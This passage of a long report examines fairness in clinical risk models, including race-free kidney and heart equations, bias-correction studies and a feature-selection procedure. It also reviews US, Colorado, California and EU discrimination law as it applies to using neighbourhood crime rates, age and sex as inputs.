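Many patients did not benefit from the correction. At one hospital, 274 Black patients were eligible for extra waiting time, but 38% lacked the laboratory records to prove it, and only 40% received any (*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. A health system that corrects a model should therefore also look for people harmed by the old scores, and keep the records needed to find them.

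### Heart risk without race

PREVENT, the US heart-risk equations that omit race, performs at least as well as the older equations that included it. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the old and new equations in 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. Both ranked patients by risk about equally well, but the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and PREVENT was much better calibrated. In a smaller study of 1,998 people, 55 of whom died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, PREVENT had an AUROC of 0.77 and the older equations 0.71, with similar results for each race (*Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*).

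This shows that a good heart-risk score does not need race. It is unclear whether removing race caused the improvement, because the developers also changed much else. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, they used recent data on 3.2 million adults and added measures of kidney function.

Differences between ethnic groups also remain. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* reports calibration ratios of 0.84 in White patients, 1.06 in Filipino patients and 1.39 in Korean patients, where 1 is ideal. An audit that grouped all Asian patients together would have found a ratio of 1.18 and missed the differences among them.

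Switching risk equations can unintentionally harm a particular group. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that PREVENT gives people with HIV lower scores than the older equations did, which means far fewer of them would get a strong recommendation for statins. The study had no data on later heart attacks, but earlier research suggests that even the older equations underestimated this group's risk. Guidelines would need a lower cut-off for people with HIV, or a recalibrated equation, to avoid undertreating them.

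### Correcting the polysocial risk score

Correction algorithms promise to reduce a gap without removing any feature. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk*, tried several on a model that used neighbourhood crime. It predicted whether 10,192 Florida patients with type 2 diabetes would enter hospital within a year. The inputs combined personal circumstances, such as housing and insurance, with 114 measures of the patient's surroundings, including rates of murder, aggravated assault and vehicle theft. (The paper says that it averaged these measures over a radius of 250 miles, which would cover most of Florida and is presumably a mistake.)

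The personal inputs alone gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71, the area inputs alone 0.60 to 0.62, and both together 0.72. In a ridge regression with all the inputs, the share of true cases that the model missed was 1.44 times as high among Black patients as among White patients. The researchers tested three corrections:

- The disparate impact remover changes the inputs before training, so that each has a similar distribution in every group. It cut the ratio to 1.07 and the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.710.
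- Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the patient's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guesses succeed. It also reduced the gap at an acceptable cost in accuracy.
- Calibrated equalised odds changes the scores after training. It came closest to equal miss rates, but the AUROC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

Huang and colleagues chose the first. For Hispanic patients, though, the first two corrections overshot and left the model biased against White patients. The disparate impact remover also changes what a crime rate means. If it works fully, it gives the typical Black patient and the typical White patient the same value, even if one lives amid twice as much crime, which would discard useful information in world one.

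The study's own figures suggest a simpler solution. XGBoost ranked patients about as well as the ridge regression and had a miss-rate ratio of 1.03 for Black patients with no correction at all. This table gives its ratios with different inputs:

| Inputs to XGBoost | Black patients' miss rate divided by White patients' | Hispanic patients' miss rate divided by White patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and area | 1.03 | 1.22 |
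| Personal only | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Area only | 1.24 | 1.63 |

Leaving out the area data would therefore have lowered AUROC by one or two hundredths and brought the miss rates close to equal. The Hispanic figures are rough because the whole study had only 495 Hispanic patients. The researchers did not remove the crime rates separately, so the table cannot show how much of the gap came from them.

In 2026, Gou and colleagues adapted the score to 17,857 adults in primary care, of whom 4.2% entered hospital within a year. This version used 13 personal inputs and no area data. The original model did worse than chance on these patients, with AUROCs around 0.40. After retraining on local data, the best version reached 0.671, and 15.1% of patients in the top 1% of predicted risk entered hospital, compared with 0.9% in the bottom tenth.

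Gou and colleagues compared training on the original data with two ways of balancing them, duplicating the patients who entered hospital or discarding many of those who did not. They did not test a correction algorithm. They report that the original data gave both the best AUROC and the most equal miss rates, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.00. But the model trained on these data missed about 99% of cases in every group, so its equality is worthless to patients. Discarding data cut the miss rate to 38% among Black patients and 39% among White patients, but only to 54% among Hispanic patients.

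The researchers recommend a cut-off at which the model finds 32% of cases, so the near-perfect ratios do not describe the model as the researchers propose to use it. A developer should always report the miss rates along with their ratio.

### When corrections fail on later data

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, tested bias corrections on models that predict crime rates in the wards of Bristol, England. The study did not cover health prediction, but it used the kind of government data from which developers take area-level features. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference in average error between wards with high and low shares of a given racial or religious group.

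One study tested four corrections, which duplicated, blended, perturbed or reweighted the training records, on four types of model and four group characteristics. It split the data once by time, training on 2016 to 2021 and testing on 2022, and once at random. The corrections reduced the gap between groups by more than 25% in only nine of the 128 results, and only three of those nine used the split by time. Some corrections widened the gap. Adding random noise to the records raised a neural network's gap between wards with many and few Chinese residents from 13.2 to 24.4 crimes per 1,000 people.

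Bo and colleagues blame the data, because more than half of the features shifted significantly between 2016 and 2022. This was partly due to the pandemic and perhaps to a change in the rules on free school meals. The figures on race and religion came from a census held once a decade. Corrections that rebalance old records assume that new records will look similar. The random split hides this problem because its training and test records come from the same years.

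Removing race and religion from the inputs left most of the gaps in place. The gap for Chinese residents was 13.4 with them and 13.5 without them. Bo and colleagues call the changes slight, but removal did help in places, reducing the gap for White residents from 2.5 to 0.6. Absolute errors also tend to be larger where crime is higher, so some of the gaps may reflect busy central wards rather than unfairness to a group. The study is a good reason to test any correction on later data before relying on it, but one city's crime figures cannot show how often corrections fail in medicine.

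### Asking the patient

With a direct measure, a clinic may not have to choose between a useful proxy and no information. Instead of using the assault rate in a patient's district, it could ask whether the patient has experienced or witnessed violence in the past year. The answer can distinguish between neighbours who share the same district crime rate, and staff can act on it.

Questions can be biased too, if people in equal hardship answer them differently. In *A person-reported cumulative social risk measure does not show bias*, Jones, Briant and colleagues (2024) tested a questionnaire about social risks such as unstable housing, food insecurity and trouble paying for care, and found no bias by income or education. A question about violence would need its own check, since fear, shame or distrust of the clinic may lead some groups to underreport it.

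The larger obstacle to using direct measures is that clinics rarely ask patients for them. Huang and colleagues cite a national network of US health centres that had screened only 2% of patients for social needs. In the data that Gou and colleagues used, smoking was unknown for 99% of patients and drug use for all of them. A model trained on such records may learn more from whether a patient was asked than from the answer. A programme that plans to use direct measures has to collect them first, preferably by asking every patient during a trial period, and let people decline without losing care.

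### A decision sequence for each feature

Developers should keep age in a medical model by default, but check which other factors it stands in for. If age matters partly because insurance or length of record changes with it, they should add those measures and refit the model. They should then compare the models with and without age within age bands, at the cut-off the programme actually uses. If age still improves decisions, it should stay, but developers should check whether it pushes younger people with several risk factors below the cut-off. A longer prediction period may serve those people better than removing age. If a high score brings a burden, age needs a stronger justification than accuracy.

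For sex, the developer should first establish whether the column records legal sex, biology or gender, and use the one that bears on the disease. The developer should then check whether doctors test and diagnose women and men equally well and, if they don't, improve the labels before going further. Where a direct measure exists, such as a history of sexual trauma, the developer should add it and see how much weight the model still gives sex. Sex should stay in a supportive model if it raises net benefit for one sex without lowering it for the other. If the model is used to impose burdens, the developer should consider averaging out the effect of sex.

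A recorded crime rate should start outside the model, because it is costly to match to patients, often incomplete and seldom shown to help. To earn a place, it should pass these steps in order:

1. Fit the model with and without the crime rate, and test both on later patients and new areas. If net benefit does not clearly improve, leave it out.
2. Add direct measures, such as exposure to violence, income or housing. If the crime rate loses most of its weight, use those measures instead.
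3. Add each protected group in turn. If the crime rate keeps its weight, it is probably not working as a proxy for that group, and a supportive programme can use it. If the weight falls sharply, drop the crime rate or average out the group.
4. Before averaging out in a supportive programme, calculate how many cases it would hide in the group at higher risk. If the number is large, find another way to reach those people, such as offering the service to everyone at the clinics they use.
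5. For a burdensome use, leave the crime rate out unless it has passed the first three steps and the people affected can see and challenge their scores.
6. Repeat the tests at least once a year, and whenever the police change how they record crime. If a correction has stopped working, withdraw the feature until a new one passes.

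## United States law

The main federal law on discrimination in health-risk prediction is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to tools that help clinicians make decisions. The regulation requires hospitals to look for tools that use age or sex, but not tools that use a neighbourhood crime rate.

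### Who and what the law covers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces Section 1557 through its Office for Civil Rights (OCR). The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) apply to any health programme that directly or indirectly receives HHS money, to HHS's own programmes, and to the insurance marketplaces that the Act created. If an organisation's main business is health, as with a hospital, clinic, pharmacy or health insurer, the rules apply to everything it does. They do not apply to employers' decisions about health benefits for their own staff.

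The statute also applies to programmes that federal agencies run, so its wording appears to cover REACH VET, the Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide-risk model. HHS's regulation, however, does not extend to other departments.

A company that builds a model has duties under Section 1557 only if the company itself receives federal assistance. The hospital that uses the model can't pass its own duties on to the company. In its official explanation of the 2024 rule (the preamble), OCR states that organisations cannot "contract away their civil rights obligations".

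The regulation applies to any "patient care decision support tool", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. This includes flowcharts, formulas and online calculators as well as machine learning. A printed rule that flags all men under 35 would count, so replacing a model with an age-and-sex rule doesn't avoid the regulation. The definition also includes software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes tools for billing, scheduling, fraud detection and staffing if they are unrelated to clinical decisions.

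A model used only to set insurance premiums would probably fall outside 92.210 for that reason, although Section 1557's general ban still binds a covered insurer. Another part of the Affordable Care Act gives stronger protection by allowing most health plans in the individual and small-group markets to vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, family size and broad rating area. Insurers can't raise premiums for those plans because of a customer's health-risk score or the crime rate on their street.

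### The ban and the two duties

The text of 92.210, reproduced in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, has three parts:

1. **A general ban.** A covered organisation must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of these tools.
2. **A duty to identify.** It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to find the tools it uses whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
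3. **A duty to mitigate.** For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use.

The general ban has applied since 5 July 2024 and the two duties since 1 May 2025. Many diagnoses describe disabilities, so most clinical models probably have at least one input that triggers the duty to identify.

To judge whether an organisation has made a reasonable effort, OCR may consider its size and resources, and expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. OCR may also ask whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended, whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, and whether the organisation has a process for evaluating tools.

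If a hospital has reason to believe that a tool uses one of the six characteristics, or should know that the tool could discriminate, OCR expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer. It doesn't have to obtain the developer's training data. OCR says a hospital might learn of a problem from medical journals, professional associations or reliable press reports. The 2022 proposal for the rule also listed types of tools that might discriminate by race, including those that assess the risk of urinary tract infection, so a hospital that kept using the 2018 version of UTICalc would find it hard to claim that it didn't know of the risk.

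The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) does not prescribe a method for mitigating bias. It suggests written policies, staff training and monitoring, and gives the example of replacing the race-adjusted kidney equation with the newer one. It decided not to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, partly because of the cost, so a patient may never learn of grounds for a complaint. One commenter asked for a safe harbour for hospitals that use a tool within its intended purpose, but OCR did not create one. Each hospital remains responsible for its own use of a tool, even one approved by the Food and Drug Administration, because bias can enter when the hospital puts the tool to use.

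If OCR finds discrimination, it can require a remedy for people who have already left the programme and for those who would have taken part had the discrimination not occurred. To be able to find these people, a hospital needs to keep its old scores and a record of which version of the model produced them.

### Exceptions for age

Using age as an input triggers the duty to identify, but age is the easiest of the listed inputs to defend. OCR acknowledges that age is more likely than race to have a clinical purpose, and that its use may require little mitigation. A hospital may be able to meet its duty by showing that age is clinically indicated in the tool, or that its use follows evidence-based practice and doesn't result in discrimination.

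The Age Discrimination Act of 1975, whose standards Section 1557 borrows, also contains an exception. It permits an organisation to take age into account where this is necessary for a programme's normal operation or for a goal set by statute. HHS's age regulation, 45 CFR 91.13, sets four conditions, all of which the organisation must meet:

- It uses age as a measure or approximation of some other characteristic.
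- The programme has to measure or approximate that characteristic in order to operate normally or reach its statutory goal.
- Age is a reasonable way to do so.
- Measuring the characteristic directly in each person is impractical.

The exception allows age to serve as a proxy only where measuring the underlying characteristic directly is impractical. A model that uses age to approximate the gradual stiffening of arteries, which a clinic can't easily measure in every patient, could meet all four conditions. If age matters mainly because patients over 65 have had insurance for longer, the fourth condition is a problem, since the hospital could count months of cover from its own records. Adding direct measures and refitting the model, as advised earlier, therefore serves a legal purpose as well as a statistical one.

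A second exception in the Act covers factors other than age that affect age groups differently. Under HHS's regulation, an organisation may use such a factor if the factor has a direct and substantial relationship to the programme's normal operation or statutory goal. A crime rate that mostly raises the scores of young adults would have to meet that standard.

### Sex, and the parts of the rule that a court removed

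Using sex as an input also triggers the duty to identify. OCR gives no worked example for sex, but the reasoning about age suggests that a hospital should have evidence that sex improves the prediction for a medical reason and that the tool does not underserve women or men. If doctors had underdiagnosed women in the records used to train a model, a hospital would find it hard to defend the model by citing its accuracy on those records.

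The 2024 rule originally defined sex discrimination to include discrimination by gender identity. On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi ruled in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* that HHS had exceeded its authority in doing so. The court vacated, meaning voided, parts of the rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. An official notice of June 2026 in the Federal Register lists them:

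| Provision vacated in part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 45 CFR 92.101(a)(2)(iv) | Gender identity in the definition of sex discrimination |
| 45 CFR 92.206(b)(1)–(4) | Equal access to health programmes |
| 45 CFR 92.207(b)(3)–(5) | Health insurance coverage |
| 45 CFR 92.208 | Marital, parental and family status |
| 45 CFR 92.8(b)(1) and 92.10(a)(1)(i) | Written policies and public notices |
| 42 CFR 438.3(d)(4), 438.206(c)(2), 440.262, 460.98(b)(3) and 460.112(a) | Medicaid and a care programme for frail older people |

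Section 92.210 is not on the list. The notice states that the other provisions remain in force, and the published code still included the section's compliance dates in mid-July 2026.

The ruling affects how 92.210 applies to some inputs. A column that records legal sex or sex assigned at birth still triggers the duty to identify, even if its heading is "gender", but one that records only gender identity probably no longer does, at least in HHS's enforcement. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to find out which of these a column contains.

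### Whether the ban reaches a crime rate

A neighbourhood crime rate measures none of the six characteristics, so it doesn't trigger the duty to identify. OCR considered extending that duty to indirect measures but decided against it because there are so many. However, it states in the preamble that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination as a general principle of civil rights law. It advises organisations to "exercise caution" with tools known to use indirect measures, because these could result in prohibited discrimination.

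A hospital therefore need not search for every tool that uses a crime rate, but it can still break the law by using one. *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, from NHeLP, a US legal advocacy group for people on low incomes, argues that this leaves a gap and that the duties should extend to every tool in use, since bias can occur whatever the inputs are. The criticism is fair, because a hospital is unlikely to discover a proxy in a model it never examines for them. OCR would point to the burden, since a duty to identify indirect measures could cover almost every variable in use.

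The gap may be smaller in practice, because a model that uses a crime rate will usually also use age or sex, and either one brings the whole tool under the duty to mitigate. That duty concerns discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", not just from the listed input. On this reading, a hospital that finds age in a model must also consider the crime rate's effect. The reading isn't certain, since OCR also writes that mitigation may vary with the input that brought the tool to attention.

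| Input | Triggers the duty to identify? | What the hospital should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | A very strong medical reason, since OCR calls race "highly suspect" |
| Age | Yes | A clinical purpose, or the conditions of the age exception |
| Sex | Yes | A medical reason, and labels that are sound for women and men |
| Recorded crime rate | No | That it does not work as a proxy for a protected group |

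An input that is an estimate of a patient's race from name and address is a borderline case. It is indirect, but its only purpose is to measure race, so a cautious hospital would treat it as race.

The regulation does not define proxy discrimination or set a statistical test for it. Comparing models with and without the group is a sensible way to gather evidence, but a hospital cannot assume that passing this comparison will satisfy an investigator. That depends largely on whether the law forbids only intentional discrimination or harmful effects as well.

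### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is the effect of a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification, similar to indirect discrimination in European law.

Suppose an insurer used the crime-rate flags from world one, where risk depends only on the area, to decide whose treatment needs an extra review before paying for it. The review would apply to 60% of the healthy members of group B and 14% of those in group A.

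An investigator looking for disparate treatment would ask why the insurer chose the crime rate. The insurer applies the same rule to everyone, so it would break the law only if it chose that rule at least partly in order to burden B, not if it merely knew the rule would have that effect. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about sex discrimination under the Constitution, the US Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

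An investigator looking for disparate impact would start with the unequal burden and ask the insurer to justify it. The insurer could answer that the scores are accurate, and the investigator would then ask whether another method, such as using each patient's own medical history, would serve the purpose with less harm to B. The insurer's answer would be weaker in world two, where risk depends only on the group, because 900 members of A would face reviews despite a risk of only 1%, and the crime rate would not predict risk within either group.

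Disparate impact suits algorithms better than a test of intent because a fitting procedure has no motives. Nobody designed the care-management algorithm to rank Black patients below White patients who were less ill. An investigator who had to prove intent would have needed to show that people at the company or the hospital wanted that result.

The concept of disparate treatment also applies to some corrections for bias. Adding race to a model, or recalibrating its scores by race, could be unlawful even when it makes the scores more accurate for both groups, because a patient's race then affects the score. Measuring a model's performance by race carries much less legal risk because it doesn't change any patient's score.

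### The July 2026 change to Title VI

Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. Title VI doesn't cover age or sex. HHS's Title VI regulations had long prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the ban on discriminatory effects.

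On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule that ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations at once. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment. It removed the provisions that

- prohibited criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin
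- required organisations that had discriminated in the past to take affirmative action to overcome the effects
- allowed organisations to give special consideration to race, colour or national origin in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

HHS argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the old provisions went beyond the statute. It also argues that the provisions encouraged organisations to balance their figures by race to avoid investigation. Paula Stannard, OCR's director, said HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". HHS added that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns and increases compliance costs. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order and a similar rule from the Justice Department (2025), although HHS says it would have acted without the order.

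Critics mainly addressed the Justice Department's rule, but their arguments apply equally to HHS's. Rosenbaum (2026), an emerita professor of health law at George Washington University, objects that Title VI prohibits "discrimination" without limiting the word to intentional acts. The first regulations, written soon after Congress passed the law, also covered effects, which is evidence of how people understood it at the time. Rosenbaum credits the old test with improving decisions about where to put clinics and when to provide interpreters. NHeLP warns that harmful effects in health care will now be harder to find and remedy.

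Both sides have serious arguments about what the statute means, and the Supreme Court's *Sandoval* decision left open whether the old regulations were valid. HHS is right that pressure for equal figures can do harm, as equalising sensitivity would in world one, but the disparate-impact test allowed unequal figures if an organisation could justify them. HHS's announcement gives no example of a hospital that made worse medical decisions to avoid an investigation. For health-risk classifiers, the critics' argument about enforcement is stronger than HHS's, because most known failures of these models were unintended.

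### What remains under Section 1557

The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. It left 92.210 in place, so hospitals must still look for tools that use race and try to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The separate regulations on age, sex and disability also stayed in place. In race cases, HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, in deciding whether discrimination was intentional. If an insurer learned from an audit that a crime rate was only a proxy for race and kept using it without a medical reason, that would be some evidence of intent.

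It is unclear whether Section 1557 still prohibits unintended disparate impact by race. Its regulation requires organisations to obey the specific prohibitions in HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer include one on discriminatory effects. However, under the same regulation, these specific prohibitions do not limit its general ban on discrimination. Rosenbaum regards disparate impact as a core feature of Section 1557. HHS could reply that the statute takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so the ban can't be wider than Title VI's.

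HHS is therefore unlikely to act against a hospital solely because an accurate model that uses crime rates has unequal effects by race. A later administration could take a different view, and the model may still be in use then. Developers would be wise to keep records they could use to answer a disparate-impact complaint, including why they chose the crime rate, what it added to the prediction and which alternatives they tested.

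Programmes that use race to help an underserved group have also lost some support. The regulation under Section 1557 still permits voluntary steps to overcome conditions that have limited a group's participation, but those steps must not themselves discriminate. Offering a service to everyone at clinics in underserved areas is legally safer than lowering the cut-off for one racial group.

### Disclosure by software developers

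Hospitals need to know a model's inputs to assess them, and since January 2025 a rule known as HTI-1 has required some developers to disclose them. ONC, the HHS office that certifies electronic record systems, issued the rule. Hospitals need certified systems to take part in certain Medicare programmes. The rule covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of a certified system, so it may not cover a model that a hospital built itself or bought separately.

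Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 items, called source attributes, that developers had to make available for each tool. They include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. Many people call this list a model card. OCR expected the list to help hospitals comply with 92.210 by letting them find out whether a tool used race, sex, age or another listed characteristic. Developers also had to carry out risk management.

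In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model cards. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, attributes their removal to a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and to the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still removes the model cards. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule.

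According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 27 December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The disclosure duties are therefore still law in early December 2026 but will end by the new year.

The lack of clinical usefulness is a weak reason for removing HTI-1's disclosure duties. A busy doctor may never open a model card, but the people who choose and audit a hospital's software need the information in it. Once the disclosure duties end, hospitals will still have their own duties under 92.210 and will have to obtain the same facts by contract.

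Such a contract should require a full list of inputs, including area-level features, which a vendor might otherwise describe as "social risk data". For a crime rate, the contract should also specify the source, the years covered, the size of the area and how the model handles missing data. The hospital should have the right to test the scores by group and to learn of any change to the inputs before it takes effect. A small clinic that lacks the bargaining power to get these terms could ask its professional association or a larger health system to negotiate for several buyers together.

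### State laws

HHS's regulation does not override state or local laws that give additional protection against discrimination. The state law most relevant to neighbourhood crime rates is Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021. It applies to insurers that use outside data about consumers, or algorithms and predictive models that rely on such data. The statute's examples of outside data include a person's location, home ownership, education and court records, so a crime rate matched to a customer's address would very probably count.

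The Colorado law prohibits unfair discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression, but doesn't list age. The definition doesn't require intent. It covers the use of outside data that correlate with a protected group when that use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and the data's reasonable correlation with the insurer's business, such as its losses, doesn't fully explain the outcome.

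This is closer to a test for disparate impact than to one for proxies, and the two can give different results. Suppose a life insurer used the crime-only scores to set prices, and the illness determined its losses. The average score would be 2.43% for group B and 1.77% for group A in both worlds. Those are the groups' true risks in world one, but in world two the true risks are 3.86% for B and 1% for A, so B would pay more than A on average, but the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in risk. A regulator who compared only group averages might accept the prices in both worlds, even though in world two the crime rate predicts losses only because of where members of B live. To detect this, the regulator would have to compare customers within each kind of area.

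Colorado's insurance regulator has applied the law in stages. Its rules on governance and risk management have covered life insurers since November 2023, and in October 2025 it extended them to car insurers and health benefit plans.

A second Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-205 (2024), is much broader, but its status is less certain. As passed, it required developers and users of AI systems that strongly influence important decisions, including those about health care and insurance, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It covered age as well as race and sex. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and may have amended it since.

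California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires the algorithms that health insurers use to review treatment to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. These tools must not discriminate directly or indirectly in violation of state or federal law, and only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could not lawfully refuse a treatment just because a model gave a high score to everyone in the patient's neighbourhood.

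## European Union and British law

European Union and British law both ban indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in US law, and neither requires proof of a motive. A hospital or insurer can therefore break the law by using a neighbourhood crime rate that a developer added to a model in good faith, if it disadvantages an ethnic group without sufficient reason. The EU also has an AI Act, but its main duties for health-risk models will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

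### Direct and indirect discrimination

The EU's Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in areas that include health care, social security, housing, and goods and services. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has an objective justification.

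To justify a rule, an organisation must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. A rule is appropriate if it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary if no other measure would achieve it with less harm. The harm must also be proportionate to the aim. This defence does not apply to direct discrimination by ethnic origin, for which the exceptions are very narrow.

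A claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and these can include statistics. The organisation must then prove that it did not discriminate. A group audit could provide evidence for either side.

Age has the weakest protection in this field. EU legislation on age discrimination covers employment but not medical care or insurance, so protection depends mostly on national law. Where national law applies, a clinic that offers a scan from the age of 65 could defend the age limit by citing its aim of finding disease early, evidence that risk rises with age, and the lack of a practical alternative. The last argument would fail if the clinic already had a better measure of risk on file.

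A model that takes sex as an input explicitly distinguishes between women and men, so the main question is whether their situations are comparable. According to the preamble to Directive 2004/113 on sex discrimination in goods and services, differences in health care that result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination. This supports separate heart-risk equations where heart disease behaves differently in each sex. It gives less support to using sex as a proxy for caring duties or past assault.

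A crime rate is neutral on its face, so the question is whether using it is indirect discrimination. An insurer that gave extra reviews to everyone in high-crime areas would face much the same questions as in a US disparate-impact case. Accurate scores would not be enough to justify the rule, which must also be necessary.

### Test-Achats and sex in insurance prices

Directive 2004/113 barred insurers from charging women and men different premiums, or paying them different benefits, under contracts made after 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let member states make exceptions where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium made an exception for life insurance. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's highest court whether Article 5(2) was valid.

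The Council, which represents the member states' governments, defended the exception. It argued that women and men might not be in comparable situations, because insurers group people by statistical risk, which can differ by sex. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law. The directive aimed at equal premiums and benefits, so it already treated women and men as comparable. An exception with no end date worked against that aim, and the court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

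The court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010), the court's adviser had gone further and objected to using sex as a substitute for other characteristics. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking and other habits, which are harder to measure than sex but are not specific to either sex.

An EU insurer therefore cannot use a health-risk score that includes sex to set a customer's premium, however well calibrated the score is. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow factors that correlate with sex if they are genuine risk factors in their own right. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's test for a proxy, which depends on why a feature predicts the outcome.

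The judgment has little bearing on clinical models. The directive covers only insurance that is private, voluntary and separate from employment. The court relied on a rule about premiums that has no equivalent for treatment. The court did not consider age or area, so insurers may still use either unless another law prevents them.

### CHEZ and the electricity meters

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company CHEZ put every customer's meter in the district on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while in other districts it installed meters at 1.7 metres. Nikolova thought her bills were too high but could not read her meter to check them, and in 2008 she complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission.

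CHEZ said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections, which were dangerous and costly. The commission ruled against the company twice, first for indirect and later for direct discrimination. On the company's second appeal, a court in Sofia referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. According to EU Law Analysis (2015), a judge at the hearing asked whether the company's engineers knew individual customers' payment records when they chose whose meters to raise. The company's lawyer said that the engineers looked at the situation of the district and that customers could not appeal.

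In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive protected Nikolova, who was not Roma but suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. A white patient in a mainly Black district could make the same argument about a model that used the district's crime rate.

On direct discrimination, the court told the Sofia judges to ask whether the residents' ethnic origin had determined CHEZ's decision. They could consider that CHEZ raised meters only in Roma districts, that in other cases it had blamed Roma for most of the tampering, and that it had produced no evidence of the damage. If these facts suggested discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

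If CHEZ could prove that, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The company's criterion was whether a home stood in a district with many recorded cases of tampering. The court called this apparently neutral but found that it put Roma at a particular disadvantage. The disadvantage did not have to be especially serious. CHEZ had wanted to compare Gizdova mahala only with districts that had similar levels of tampering, according to a commentary in EU Law Analysis. The court instead compared it with all the districts the company served in the town.

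Preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, and raising the meters probably helped. But the company had to prove that tampering had taken place and remained a major risk, and could not just call it "common knowledge". The Sofia court also had to consider whether less restrictive methods existed. Other electricity companies had reportedly returned their meters to normal height, and newer meters could report tampering remotely. The court also had to weigh the insult to a whole district, most of whose residents had done nothing wrong. The EU judges thought the practice could probably not be justified but left the decision to the Sofia court. Before that court ruled, CHEZ agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to the Open Society Foundations.

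Of the decided cases, this one is closest to using a neighbourhood crime rate to burden the people who live there. Suppose a health service limited patients from high-crime districts to a few days' supply of opioids at a time. The service would need current evidence of misuse in those districts, and would have to explain why it could not rely on each patient's own prescription record. The rule would treat all the affected patients as suspects, although most would never have misused a drug.

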